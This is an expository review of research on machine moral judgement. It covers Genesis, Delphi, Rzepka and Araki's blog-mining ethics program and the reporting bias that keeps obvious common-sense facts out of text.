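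Borrowing knowledge from elsewhere helped less than one might expect. Winston and Holmes connected Genesis to ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts that volunteers contributed to. ConceptNet listed 43 causes of anger, including fishing, but had no equivalent of the rule "if X harms Y, X angers Y", which Genesis uses constantly. A colleague also turned ConceptNet's entries on killing into about 50 usable rules, but adding them made no important difference to Genesis's results on its test stories.

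The patterns also contain the moral vocabulary, so whoever writes them limits the possible verdicts. In one demonstration, adding the sentence "Estonia is my ally" to the account of the cyberattack made Genesis report the aggression of a bully. With "Russia is my ally", it reported that Russia was teaching Estonia a lesson. Winston and Holmes built this in to model how allegiance affects readers, but it also shows how easily the same chain of events can support opposite judgements.

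Winston and Holmes call their results "illustrations, not demonstrations", because Genesis could not read stories written for people until someone rewrote them in simple sentences. Language models can now read ordinary prose, but it remains an open question where common-sense knowledge should come from. Winston argued that people know a great deal that they have never been told and are unlikely to find written down. When a friend warned him never to wear gloves while using a table saw, he was puzzled until he imagined a glove catching in the blade, and then he could picture the rest without further explanation.

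### Learning right and wrong from stories

Genesis labels stories with concepts such as revenge, but it doesn't learn from them which actions people accept. Other researchers have used stories for that purpose. Emelin and colleagues' *Moral Stories* (2021) is a crowdsourced collection of short narratives, each of which sets out a norm, a situation and a person's intention, then splits into two branches. The person follows the norm in one branch and breaks it in the other, and each action has its own consequence. Because the person's goal is the same in both branches, a system has to judge the means to tell them apart, as readers do with Schank's plans.

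Riedl and Harrison's Quixote system (2016) used stories to shape behaviour directly. An agent whose only goal is to bring home some medicine quickly might take it without paying. Quixote learned a script, or usual sequence of events, from people's stories about such errands, then rewarded the agent for following it, including waiting in line and paying. This works when the usual action is also the right one, but it helps less when someone collapses in the queue and the agent should abandon the errand.

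Xi and Singh (2023), in *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*, studied how people respond to stories about real conflicts on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters give a verdict and often quote the sentence they are responding to, which Xi and Singh call a "moral spark". They collected 24,672 posts and 175,988 comments from 2013 to 2021. About 20% of the sentences in these posts were sparks.

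To find out what sets sparks apart, they matched sentences to events in ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events that also records how people see those who take part in them. For instance, people see someone who forces others to do things as controlling. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each event changed the odds that a commenter would quote the sentence:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + βx + a term for the type of event

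Here p is the probability that the sentence is a spark, and x is the feature under study. The odds are p / (1 − p), and each one-unit increase in x multiplies the odds by e^β, the odds ratio. Events that attracted attention had odds ratios from 1.42 to 3.33. With these ratios, a sentence that would otherwise have a 20% chance of being a spark has a chance of about 26% to 45%.

Events that suggest a bad character, such as threatening someone, were more likely to be sparks and were associated with more blame. Being bullied also drew attention but was associated with less blame. Xi and Singh connect this with psychological research suggesting that people who judge an act also judge whether the person is good or bad. If so, a system that learns only which acts break which norms will miss these commenters' judgements of character.

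Concrete details, such as words about time, had the opposite effect. They made a sentence much less likely to be quoted, with an odds ratio as low as 0.07 among emotional events. Yet timing can decide a case, such as whether George fired before or after Alex drew the knife. Readers may rely on such details without quoting them. The sparks therefore show what provokes people to comment, which may differ from what they need to know to judge.

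The study has other limits. It finds associations, so it can't show that a quoted sentence caused the verdict. A commenter may quote a sentence only to dispute it. Programs extracted the events and verdicts, and a check of 500 comments found false positives in 5% and false negatives in 6% of the verdicts. The analysis of blame included only comments that judged the author simply right or simply wrong, which leaves out disputes in which everyone or nobody was at fault.

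### How far the argument goes

People can judge many acts from a short description, often because the description is already a small story. Nobody needs more background to condemn "he tortured the cat for fun", since "for fun" supplies a motive and rules out the excuse that a vet was treating the animal. Other short descriptions, such as "helping a friend move house", rely on assumptions that usually hold. People need to understand the story when something might overturn those assumptions, for example if the friend is moving stolen furniture.

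This claim is weaker than Winston's. His Strong Story Hypothesis is that the ability to tell, understand and recombine stories separates human intelligence from that of other primates, and he takes story understanding to be the foundation of all human thinking. Even if he is wrong about that, moral judgement may often require connecting events.

A more practical worry is that stories contain too much conflict. Winston chose Shakespeare because the plots are rich in power, emotion and consequences, and Genesis found four instances of revenge in three of the plays. People find it hard to tell dull stories even when they try. When Bower and colleagues asked students for a completely ordinary, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, the students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures or describe their frustration at long waits. The researchers had to ask for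 lists of actions instead.

Conflict stories can still teach a system what distinguishes revenge from self-defence, but they are a poor guide to how often either occurs. A system that based its expectations on them might mistake an ordinary purchase of rat poison for part of a murder plot. Genesis has some protection against this because it uses its rules containing "may" only to explain events that have already happened. A system that learns frequencies from stories lacks that protection unless it is also trained on accounts of uneventful days.

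The person telling a story can also shape how readers judge the people in it. On r/AmITheAsshole, the narrator is one of the people in the dispute and can influence readers without lying outright, through details as small as the choice of a verb. Winston and Holmes describe a version of Genesis that retells *Hansel and Gretel* to make the woodcutter look good, by emphasising his likeable actions and deleting the unlikeable ones.

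Readers can partly protect themselves from a dishonest narrator by assuming honesty only until the story gives them reason not to. *Story Understanding. . . Calculemus!*, by Michael, gives a formal account of how this might work. A reader has many background rules, some weaker than others, and gives up the weakest when they can't all fit the story. In Michael's example, a conversation about lunch makes sense only if the reader drops the assumption that people don't lie. This method catches a narrator whose story conflicts with itself or with common knowledge, but it misses a consistent story that leaves out one sentence. If George invents the knife when he describes the night at the bar, his account will still be consistent, and a judge would learn more by asking Martha.

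## Systems that learned moral judgement from text

Winston's team wrote the common-sense rules for Genesis by hand. Two other projects tried to get such knowledge from existing text. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University built a program that looks up an act in a large collection of blogs and counts the good and bad things that bloggers mention afterwards. Delphi learned from 1.7 million written judgements. If text contains enough everyday knowledge for moral judgement, both systems should agree with people about ordinary acts, and still agree when small details change.

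### Counting consequences in blogs

Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, give their agent a single rule, which is to always try to increase the user's well-being, "but never violate common sense". Without common sense, a robot could commit a crime while following a harmless order, for example by stealing coffee when told "grab me a cup of coffee". A robot that only avoids killing might call the police when its owner plans to kill some time, or refuse to clean because cleaning kills germs. Nobody could write a rule for every such case, so the agent consults other people's experience.

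It judges short acts, such as "driving a car", in five steps:

1. Split the phrase. A parser divides the Japanese input into a noun, a particle and a verb.
2. Write the queries. The program puts the verb into 15 conditional forms, roughly "if one drives a car" and its variants. Sentences that begin this way often go on to mention a consequence.
3. Search the blogs. The program looks for exact matches in 5.5 billion words of Japanese blogs and retrieves up to 100 passages for each query. It drops duplicates and sentences that are very short or very long.
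4. Count the consequences. The program looks for 258 words and phrases that the researchers sorted into good and bad. Some name emotions, such as joy or fear, and others name social consequences, such as praise or arrest.
5. Reach a verdict from the balance between the two.

The last step uses a simple ratio:

share of good consequences = good words / (good words + bad words)

In the original setting, an act is moral if the share is above two-thirds, immoral if it is below one-third, and ambiguous in between.

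A word counts only if it comes after the act and is not negated. Without the rule about order, a sentence about a man who was unhappy for years until he married a nice girl would count against marriage.

The program stores no facts about cars or germs, so it can condemn drink-driving only if bloggers have written about the accidents and arrests that follow. Searching text for consequences also gives it a way to handle idioms. Rzepka and Araki (2014) point out in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* that a program that responds to the word "killing" labels killing time as dangerous, but a search for the causes and effects of the whole phrase can correct the mistake.

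### The test on 68 acts

Rzepka and Araki tested the program against ratings from seven Japanese students, who had scored 68 acts from −5 (most immoral) to +5 (most moral). Acts with an average below −2.5 counted as immoral, those above +2.5 as moral, and the rest as ambiguous. The program earned a full point for matching the students and half a point for a near miss, such as calling an immoral act ambiguous. It earned nothing for an opposite verdict.

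The researchers compared the program with their previous version, which searched more loosely and ignored negation. They used the F-score, which combines precision (how many of a system's answers are right) with recall (how many of the right answers it finds):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The new version's F-score was slightly lower, at 0.445 against 0.467, but it gave only two opposite verdicts, down from six. This is a reasonable trade-off for a system that gives moral advice, because calling a crime acceptable is worse than calling it ambiguous. However, the evidence is limited, because all seven raters were in their twenties and six were men.

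The new version corrected all six of the old opposite verdicts but made two new ones. It got "preventing conception" wrong because most of the bloggers who mentioned consequences were writing about their pets. It got "preventing a war" wrong partly because of a sentence saying that telling children war is a misery and a tragedy isn't enough to prevent wars. The program counted "misery" and "tragedy" as results of preventing war.

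Better parsing could fix both mistakes, but it would help less with "killing a president", where none of the sentences the search retrieved contained any of the 258 words. Readers don't need to be told that an assassination is terrible, and these bloggers had not said so in words the program could count. Rzepka and Araki suggest searching for synonyms of "president" and then for the consequences of the acts described in the results. They name low recall as one of the system's biggest drawbacks.

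Some everyday judgements also need more than a count. In their 2014 paper, Rzepka and Araki imagine someone saying "Baby is sleeping!" to a running robot vacuum cleaner. The robot has to work out that it is making the noise, that noise wakes babies, and that the speaker wants it to stop. Their program took only simple phrases such as "to poison a dog", so it could not have made these inferences.

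*Development of a System for Collecting Context Data* (Rzepka, 2022) reports on the project's later years. The Japanese system agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the English and Chinese versions managed just over 65%. The gap may come as much from the language tools and word lists as from any difference between cultures. Rzepka notes that word matching still had low recall and could not handle richer descriptions.

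He also observes that people mostly leave common sense unstated, and he tried several ways of filling it in automatically. In one, the language model BERT suggested who might be hitting whom, and where. Its suggestions leaned towards wrestlers and dungeons, which are more common on the web than in most people's lives. The project had begun by mining existing text, but he eventually hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to supply what was missing. They wrote 8,800 five-sentence stories and 21,592 sentences for testing how changes of context affect danger.

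### How Delphi was built

Delphi's makers relied on crowdworkers from the start. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes three stages of training, each continuing from the last.

Jiang and colleagues started with UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 language model that had been further trained on six sets of common-sense questions, including questions about physical objects and social situations. The model has 11 billion adjustable values. They chose it over plain T5 because moral judgement is linked to everyday knowledge, and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank for about three days.

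Most of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry, a dataset of 104,000 everyday situations taken from two Reddit forums, the advice column *Dear Abby* and a set of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Each rule consists of an action (running the blender at 5am) and a judgement (it's rude). The rest comes mainly from *Moral Stories*, from a set of short scenarios with clear-cut answers, and from social media posts that people had checked for prejudice.

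Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn this material into 1.7 million items. For example, *Moral Stories* includes an action in which Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. One version gives the action alone, another adds that he has failed a big test, and another adds that he intends to work off his frustration. Each version also appears as a question. The researchers also reversed rules of thumb, so that Delphi would learn to answer "no, it is kind" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". These variations teach a network to handle different wordings, but because of them the Norm Bank contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements.

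Delphi labels a situation as good, discretionary (the choice is up to the individual) or bad, and adds a short phrase such as "it's irresponsible". It responds to a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", with agreement or disagreement.

### What the scores measure

Delphi's headline score is 92.8% on items it had not seen in training. This is the average of the 91.2% of its answers about situations and the 94.3% of its answers about statements that crowdworkers accepted. Three workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. On the stricter task of choosing the correct label for a situation from three options, Delphi scored 80.4%. Merging the labels "good" and "discretionary" raised that score to 93.5%, so most of the errors were confusions between those two.

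In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues report 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. They conclude that general training does not fully equip a model to predict people's moral judgements. But Delphi had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on about 1.4 million items from the Norm Bank, which also supplied the test items, while GPT-4 was given no examples. With 30 examples, the older GPT-3 improved from 52.3% to 68.9% at telling bad situations from the rest. GPT-4 would probably have improved too, so part of its gap with Delphi may reflect unfamiliarity with the Norm Bank's conventions.

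A test with less training data gives better evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary text. The researchers trained a smaller version of T5 on 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training items, or roughly 1,400, and it scored 86.9%. Training on the full set raised this only to 93.2%. So few examples can't have taught the model much about blenders, bosses and funerals. It had probably learned most of that from T5's original web training text, and needed the examples mainly to learn how to express it as a verdict. However, always choosing the more common label would score about 66% on situations.

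Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations to test whether Delphi could follow changes in context, starting with a simple act and adding or altering details. For example, Delphi called mixing bleach with ammonia dangerous, but okay for an experiment, and dangerous again for an experiment without goggles. None of these phrases mentions the toxic gas that the mixture gives off. Delphi also disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, except "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

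Delphi's accuracy on these situations was 88.7%, while GPT-3 scored 75.4% with three examples and 72.6% with thirty. When added context shifted people's judgements, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, but the size of the change matched in only 74.5% of cases. These results were good for a system of its time, but the researchers wrote the test themselves, and people's everyday questions may be less tidy.

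### With and without the common-sense layer

If moral judgement requires common-sense knowledge, extra training in common sense might improve a model's judgements. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training one version of Delphi from UNICORN and another from plain T5. They also gave both starting models 100 examples from each task in ETHICS, a separate set of tests based on different moral theories. The scores below are percentages.

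| Test | Starting from T5 | Starting from UNICORN |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Full Norm Bank training** | | |
| Situations, three labels | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Situations, two labels | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Statements | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| **100 examples from ETHICS** | | |
| Justice | 33.9 | 47.6 |
| Duties | 16.9 | 24.7 |
| Virtues | 1.6 | 20.1 |
| Comparing happiness | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| Everyday morality | 69.9 | 72.8 |

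After full training on the Norm Bank, the common-sense layer made almost no difference. With only 100 examples, it helped on four of the five tasks, most of all on justice, duties and virtues. In those three tasks, items come in groups of four or five that differ only slightly, and a model gets credit only if it classifies the whole group correctly. Knowing why a small change matters should help most on such tasks. However, UNICORN had also practised answering questions, so the gains may have come from that practice rather than from its common-sense knowledge.

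The results barely weaken the claim that moral judgement requires everyday knowledge, because both versions had such knowledge. Even plain T5 had already learned from a huge amount of web text. The results do suggest that extra common-sense questions help little once a model has trained on both that text and over a million judgements. Perhaps the judgements taught Delphi the same facts, or perhaps few of the test items depended on facts that T5 lacked. A better test would compare models known to differ on one fact, using cases that depend on that fact without stating it, such as the request about the coin and the socket.

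### Where Delphi went wrong

Some of Delphi's mistakes suggest that it had learned which words go with which verdicts without learning the reasons. It rated practising drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat in secret as wrong, but as acceptable "if others don't see it". It also rated performing genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". Creating jobs usually accompanies good actions, and the phrase seems to have affected Delphi's verdict more than the act did.

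Delphi also had trouble with some idioms. The system accepted riding on someone's coat-tails while you learn the ropes, but it called telling someone to "break a leg" rude.

To reduce such errors, Jiang and colleagues built the version of Delphi with ten moral rules that an earlier section mentioned. This version collects Delphi's verdicts on an act, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, along with the verdicts of the rules. It then looks for conflicts, such as "good" for achieving a greater good and "bad" for mass genocide. To decide which verdicts to keep, it maximises

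Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the whole act and its paraphrases, and 1 for all others. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two. The formula therefore gives a higher score for keeping more verdicts and removing more contradictions. A majority vote among the remaining verdicts gives the answer.

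The change raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult, morally charged questions that the public had put to Delphi, but reduced it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. It also lets a person see which verdicts led to the answer. However, the system adds paraphrases, rules and inferred facts together, so its results don't show how much the facts contributed.

### Whose judgements Delphi learned

The people whose judgements fill the Norm Bank were mostly white, educated Americans. Other crowdworkers decided whether Delphi's answers were plausible, but Jiang and colleagues did not record these workers' backgrounds. An answer that seems reasonable to such raters can be wrong elsewhere. For example, Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although many people there consider it unclean and offensive.

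The researchers also tested Delphi for prejudice with statements that paired 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall and about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall rate to 0.2%. Some of the rejections may therefore have reflected real inequality, which text also records, rather than opinions about what people deserve. Training on corrected answers to 78,131 questions from the public roughly halved the original error rate.

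*A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to the first version of the Delphi paper, argues that Delphi has more fundamental problems than the choice of raters. One objection is that the data mix morality with other kinds of advice. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy is "it's bad", but this is unhealthy rather than immoral. The mixing also matters for measuring common sense, since a system can answer such items correctly by knowing about allergies, without making any moral judgement.

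The critique also objects to judging acts from a line of text. It cites an experiment in which people made different choices in a moral dilemma when they acted it out in virtual reality than when they read about it. If so, even a system that agrees perfectly with people who read a description may not predict what they would think if they were there.

The critique mainly objects to using majority opinion as a guide to right and wrong. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check, but the critique denies that morality works this way. Prejudice against Roma people is common in parts of Europe, and its popularity doesn't make it right. Societies have changed their views on slavery and homosexuality through argument and dissent, whereas a trained model preserves the opinions in its data, and there is nobody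 to argue with. Nobody can hold the model responsible either, and the crowdworkers have no control over the new verdicts it derives from their answers.

In a 2022 revision of their preprint, Jiang and colleagues reply that reporting common opinions is different from endorsing them. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981. They also reject the complaint that conflicting judgements are a poor basis for a moral theory. Many philosophers begin with conflicting intuitions and revise both the intuitions and their general principles until the two fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Delphi doesn't complete this process, but its data could be a starting point. The researchers add that people should not use Delphi for moral advice.

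The reply about conflicting judgements is convincing, but the comparison with a survey is less so. A survey might show that 60% of people in a country hold a view, so readers can see that 40% do not. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without showing the disagreement. It would be more like a survey if its output included how many people would agree and who they were.

### Newer models

The scores for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. The 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier found that leading general-purpose models are good at noticing what matters in a moral case.

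These results aren't comparable with Delphi's 92.8%, because they measure whether a model notices the right considerations, not whether its verdict matches a crowd's. A high score on the Norm Bank would also be weak evidence of everyday knowledge today, because many of its situations come from public websites and a newer model may have seen them during training, along with other people's verdicts. A fairer test of how much everyday knowledge a model has gained from text would use cases written after its training, with verdicts that depend on facts the description leaves out.

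## Reporting bias: why the obvious is rarely written down

Rzepka and Araki's program found no consequences it could count for "killing a president", because bloggers had not stated the obvious. Reporting bias like this arises because people tend to say no more than their listeners need and prefer to talk about what is interesting.

### Saying no more than the listener needs

The classic philosophical account of the first habit is Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which treats conversation as a joint effort in which each person contributes what its purpose requires. From this Grice derives several maxims, or rules that speakers generally follow and expect others to follow. Under two of them, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Grice compares this to helping someone mend a car. If the person needs four screws, a good helper hands over four,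 not two or six.

In *Bias in Text*, Rudinger (2017) applies the maxims to the question "What are you doing?" A student might reply that she is reading a paper for class. "Breathing, and occasionally blinking" would also be true, but it leaves out what the questioner wanted to know. Adding that the paper is poorly stapled would give more detail than the questioner needs. Someone who collected a million ordinary replies to this question would find many mentions of reading and almost none of breathing.

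Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much, because extra information might only waste time and his maxim of relevance might already exclude it. Under either maxim, speakers would leave the obvious unsaid. He also noted that extra information may mislead listeners, because they assume it has some point. In an example from the same essay, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Almost no one who works in a bank has been to prison, but the listener will now wonder whether the friend is dishonest.

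Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, found a similar effect in experiments on familiar activities such as shopping. When people read that John went grocery shopping and then "He paid the cashier!", they tended to infer that John doesn't usually pay. They were much less likely to infer this without the exclamation mark or a phrase showing that the speaker meant it as news. Kravtchenko and Demberg also cite an experiment in which people read that someone threw marbles into a pool and "some of the marbles sank". Readers often concluded that physics was working strangely that day. If readers are right to respond like this, the few texts that state the obvious are unreliable sources for learning it, since they may describe people or worlds for which it doesn't hold.

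People do sometimes say more than they need to. They ask for "the red cup" when there is only one cup on the table, and listeners rarely mind, perhaps because the colour helps them find it. People also mention obvious events to indicate when something else happened, as in "after she entered the restaurant". The maxim therefore describes a tendency, and people mainly avoid presenting obvious facts as news.

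Even with small children, who don't yet know what is obvious, parents mostly use adjectives to mark unusual features, as in "purple carrot" rather than "orange carrot". *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical* found this pattern by examining nearly 2,000 different adjective-noun pairs in conversations between parents and their children. *Remarkable Features* (2023) describes the same habit in adults talking to each other and in children themselves. Children can learn the usual colour of carrots by looking at some, which a system trained only on text can't do.

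### What people find worth reporting

The listener's needs don't explain every omission. Nobody could guess that a stranger has a scratch on his left arm, yet few people would bother to mention it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, therefore add that people report what they expect others to find interesting. They offer five hypotheses:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a sentence. They mention a blue pencil but not a yellow one. They say that a crashed car was a write-off, because the damage might have been slight, but not that they owned a book after paying for it.
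2. The more people value something, the more likely they are to report it, even if it is no surprise. News of a forest fire includes the people it killed, but rarely the chipmunks.
3. People leave out trivial facts even when they are unusual, such as the scratch.
4. The bias varies with the kind of text. Sports pages give matches more space than crimes, and a financial newspaper does neither.
5. Some basic knowledge never gets stated, because people are born with it or learn it before they can talk. For example, an object can't be in two places at once, people can't walk through walls, and they do things for reasons.

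Taken literally, the fifth hypothesis is false, since Gordon and Van Durme state in their own paper that people can't walk through walls. But such statements are rare outside philosophy and artificial intelligence research, and collecting more ordinary text would add few of them.

Gordon and Van Durme give examples of these hypotheses but do not test them. Hair colour shows how the first two can make opposite predictions. People care about appearance, so they mention brown hair even though it is common. It appears in web text more often than red hair (594,997 times against 382,989). But because red hair is unusual, it is mentioned far more often than its share of the population would suggest.

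Writers may also leave out a fact that readers would assume from another. They seldom add that a Canadian was born in Canada, but they do mention a foreign birthplace, as in "an Egyptian-born Canadian". A program that counted only stated birthplaces might therefore produce the false result that most Canadians were born abroad.

### A formula for the distortion

A simple formula captures both habits:

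frequency in text ∝ frequency in the world × chance of being reported

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For two kinds of event, A and B, this gives:

mentions of A / mentions of B = (occurrences of A / occurrences of B) × (chance of reporting A / chance of reporting B)

A system that treats the ratio of mentions of two events as the ratio of their occurrences will be right only if people are equally likely to report each event. These likelihoods can differ greatly. In the web text that Gordon and Van Durme used, "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" only 10,430 times, a ratio of 6.3. If every race had ten runners, with one winner and nine losers, people would be about 57 times as likely to report a win as a loss. Even if every race had only two runners, they would be about six times as likely.

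Embarrassment about losing can't be the whole explanation. Neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race" together appear only 22,512 times, although every winner also took part. Similarly, nearly everyone would be proud of an Academy Award nomination, but "won the academy award" is more than three times as common as "nominated for the academy award".

Rudinger describes learning from text as estimating P(world | text), the probability that the world is a certain way given what people wrote about it. Estimating this requires some idea of how people chose what to write. She cites a 2016 image-labelling system by Misra and colleagues that first estimates whether an object is in a picture and then whether a person would mention it.

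The formula is a simplification. Writers can mention one event many times, so for famous events the last term works better as the average number of mentions per event, which can be far above 1. The formula also omits invented events.

### Breathing, murder and spleens

Gordon and Van Durme took their counts from a Google collection of short word sequences, based on about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Where possible, they also counted how often a program called Knext had produced a matching claim. Knext turns sentences about particular cases into general statements, so a sentence about a man putting his hands in his pockets becomes "a person may have hands". Its sources included newspapers, novels, blogs and Wikipedia.

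| Word or phrase | Mentions in web text | Times Knext learned the claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| Breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| Hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| Inhaled | 984,613 | 5,617 |
| Exhaled | 168,985 | 4,052 |
| Was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| Was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

In the web text, "murdered" is almost four times as common as "breathed" and nearly five times as common as "hugged", even though everyone breathes thousands of times a day and very few people ever murder anyone.

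The cleanest comparison in the table is between "inhaled" and "exhaled", because people breathe out about as often as they breathe in. "Inhaled" is mentioned 5.8 times as often, and the whole difference must come from what people choose to write about and which words they use. One likely reason is that people write about inhaling smoke and fumes because it can harm them, while breathing out seldom does.

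Body parts allow a similar comparison, since almost everyone has the same ones. Phrases such as "my eyes" and "her eye" appear 18,455,030 times, about 390 times as often as the same phrases with "spleen" (47,216). Knext learned almost a million times that a person may have eyes, but only 1,568 times that a person may have a spleen. Anyone can look up whether people have spleens, so this gap is easy to fill. Gordon and Van Durme worry that similar gaps affect subtler facts that nobody has thought to list.

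Both methods give a distorted picture of life, but the Knext column shows that the size and even the direction of a distortion can depend on the method of counting. Knext produced more claims that people breathe than that they murder, whereas murder is the more common of the two in the web text. One reason is that Knext discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim. For punctuality, Knext made the distortion much worse. "Was late" is about 15 times as common as "was on time" in the web text, but more than 2,000 times as common among Knext's claims.

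### The crash figures

True frequencies are hard to find for most everyday events, but governments count crashes. Gordon and Van Durme compared US transport statistics for 2006 with mentions of phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident". The last column below shows the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
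|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The last column is an index of distortion, useful for comparing vehicles. Relative to the number of crashes, web text mentions plane crashes about 18,000 times as often as car crashes. The column doesn't mean that people wrote about 40% of the car crashes in 2006, because the mentions include crashes in other years and countries, crashes in novels, and thousands of articles about the same disaster.

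This figure is rough. The search would miss a driver who wrote "I hit a lamp post", as some may. The number of plane crashes also depends on the definition, which here covers any event that damaged the plane. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between planes and cars. Even if the true number of plane crashes were 20 times higher, the index for planes would still be about 360, roughly 900 times the index for cars.

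A system that estimated risk by dividing the mentions by the miles travelled would conclude that planes crash about 88 times as often per mile as cars, when in fact cars crash about 206 times as often as planes. It would correctly conclude that motorcycles crash more often than cars, but it would put the difference at a factor of 21 instead of about 3.

### Laughing carrots and famous ancestors

Text also contains many things that never happen. Ó Séaghdha (2010), in *Latent variable models of selectional preference*, searched Google for phrases such as "the carrot laughed" and "a manservant laughs". Google estimated 855 results for the first and none for the second. Many of the carrot results were false matches, but a significant number did describe a carrot laughing. Few people write about manservants, and those who do have little reason to record that one laughed. A laughing carrot, however,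 makes a good children's story or joke.

An event that never appears in a collection of text may be impossible, or it may just be something nobody has written about. Porada, Suleman and Cheung (2019), in *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?*, give the example of a gorilla riding a camel. This has probably never happened, and a large collection of text may well not mention it, but it is physically possible, whereas a lake riding a camel is not. To tell the two apart, a system needs to know something about gorillas and lakes as well as which words appear together.

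Selective recording can also mislead a system that doesn't learn from text. Lenat's hand-built Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it knew of from earlier times were famous. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) reports that Lenat wanted to give Cyc what "the author of an article assumes the reader already knows", which is the knowledge that writers leave out. But the staff who enter facts by hand also choose what to record, and they start with Napoleon and Shakespeare and rarely get round to the millions of forgotten farmers. A rule that most people who have ever lived were not famous would have prevented the mistake.

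### How strong is the evidence?

Gordon and Van Durme say they only "demonstrate the existence" of significant reporting bias. A full account would need real-world frequencies for many kinds of events and properties, which nobody has. Their examples are also cases where the bias is easy to see, so those examples can't show how large it is on average.

The counts are crude. The figure for "breathed" leaves out "breathe", "breathing" and "took a breath", but includes novels in which a character "breathed" a reply. The figure for "murdered" leaves out "killed". Repetition inflates other counts, since a song lyric may appear on thousands of pages. Knext also wrongly extracted the claim that lies may be true from repeated mentions of the film *True Lies*.

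Text frequency is still somewhat informative. Knext found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and only 126 of the reverse. Ó Séaghdha cites a 2003 study by Keller and Lapata in which noisy web counts were better than models trained on a smaller, cleaner collection at predicting which word combinations people judge plausible. In a test of 480 of Knext's claims, people gave higher acceptability ratings to those it had found at least twice than to those it had found once, but finding a claim many more times made little further difference.

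The web has grown enormously since 2006, but if people still leave out the obvious, more text will mostly repeat the same omissions. Gordon and Van Durme warn that reporting bias may, at worst, limit how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) raises a similar problem for models trained on captioned images and reports that only 0.2% of the data could teach them to reason about time.

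### What the bias could do to a moral judge

Gordon and Van Durme did not study moral judgement, so we can only infer how reporting bias affects a machine that makes moral judgements. The risk is clearest for a system that takes text frequencies at face value, as Rzepka and Araki's program came close to doing. Neural language models do more than count words, so separate tests are needed to find out whether they make the same mistakes.

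Suppose an act goes well 99 times out of 100, but bloggers are 50 times as likely to mention a bad outcome as a good one. The program would find 50 bad outcomes for every 99 good ones, so the share of good outcomes would be 99/149, or 66%, just short of the two-thirds it needs to call an act moral. If bloggers were 200 times as likely to mention a bad outcome, the share would fall just below one-third and the program would call the act immoral. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how reporting bias alone can change a verdict from moral to immoral. For weddings and holidays, the bias may well favour good outcomes.

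Over-reporting of harm could also make a judge too suspicious. When a man carries a screaming child out of a supermarket, he is almost always a parent with a tired toddler. Parents seldom write about this, while a kidnapping may be in the news for weeks. A judge that estimated the chance of a kidnapping from how often each event appears in text would be far too ready to accuse him.

Reporting bias could also make a judge too lenient, if the judge assumed that whatever is common is acceptable. In the web counts, being late appears 15 times as often as being on time, which makes lateness look normal. Delphi's training avoided part of this problem because crowdworkers judged acts directly, so the model did not have to infer norms from how often people break them. However, many of the situations they judged came from Reddit disputes and an advice column, where people seldom describe everyone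 behaving well.

People rarely write down the decent conduct that everyone expects, which is why the bank worker's clean record sounded odd. They don't write that they walked past an unlocked bicycle without stealing it. If a machine judge finds nothing written about an act, the act may be too harmless to mention, so unusual that nobody has done it, or so plainly wrong that nobody needs to say so. The consequences of killing a president are missing for the last reason, but a program that only counts words couldn't tell the three cases apart.

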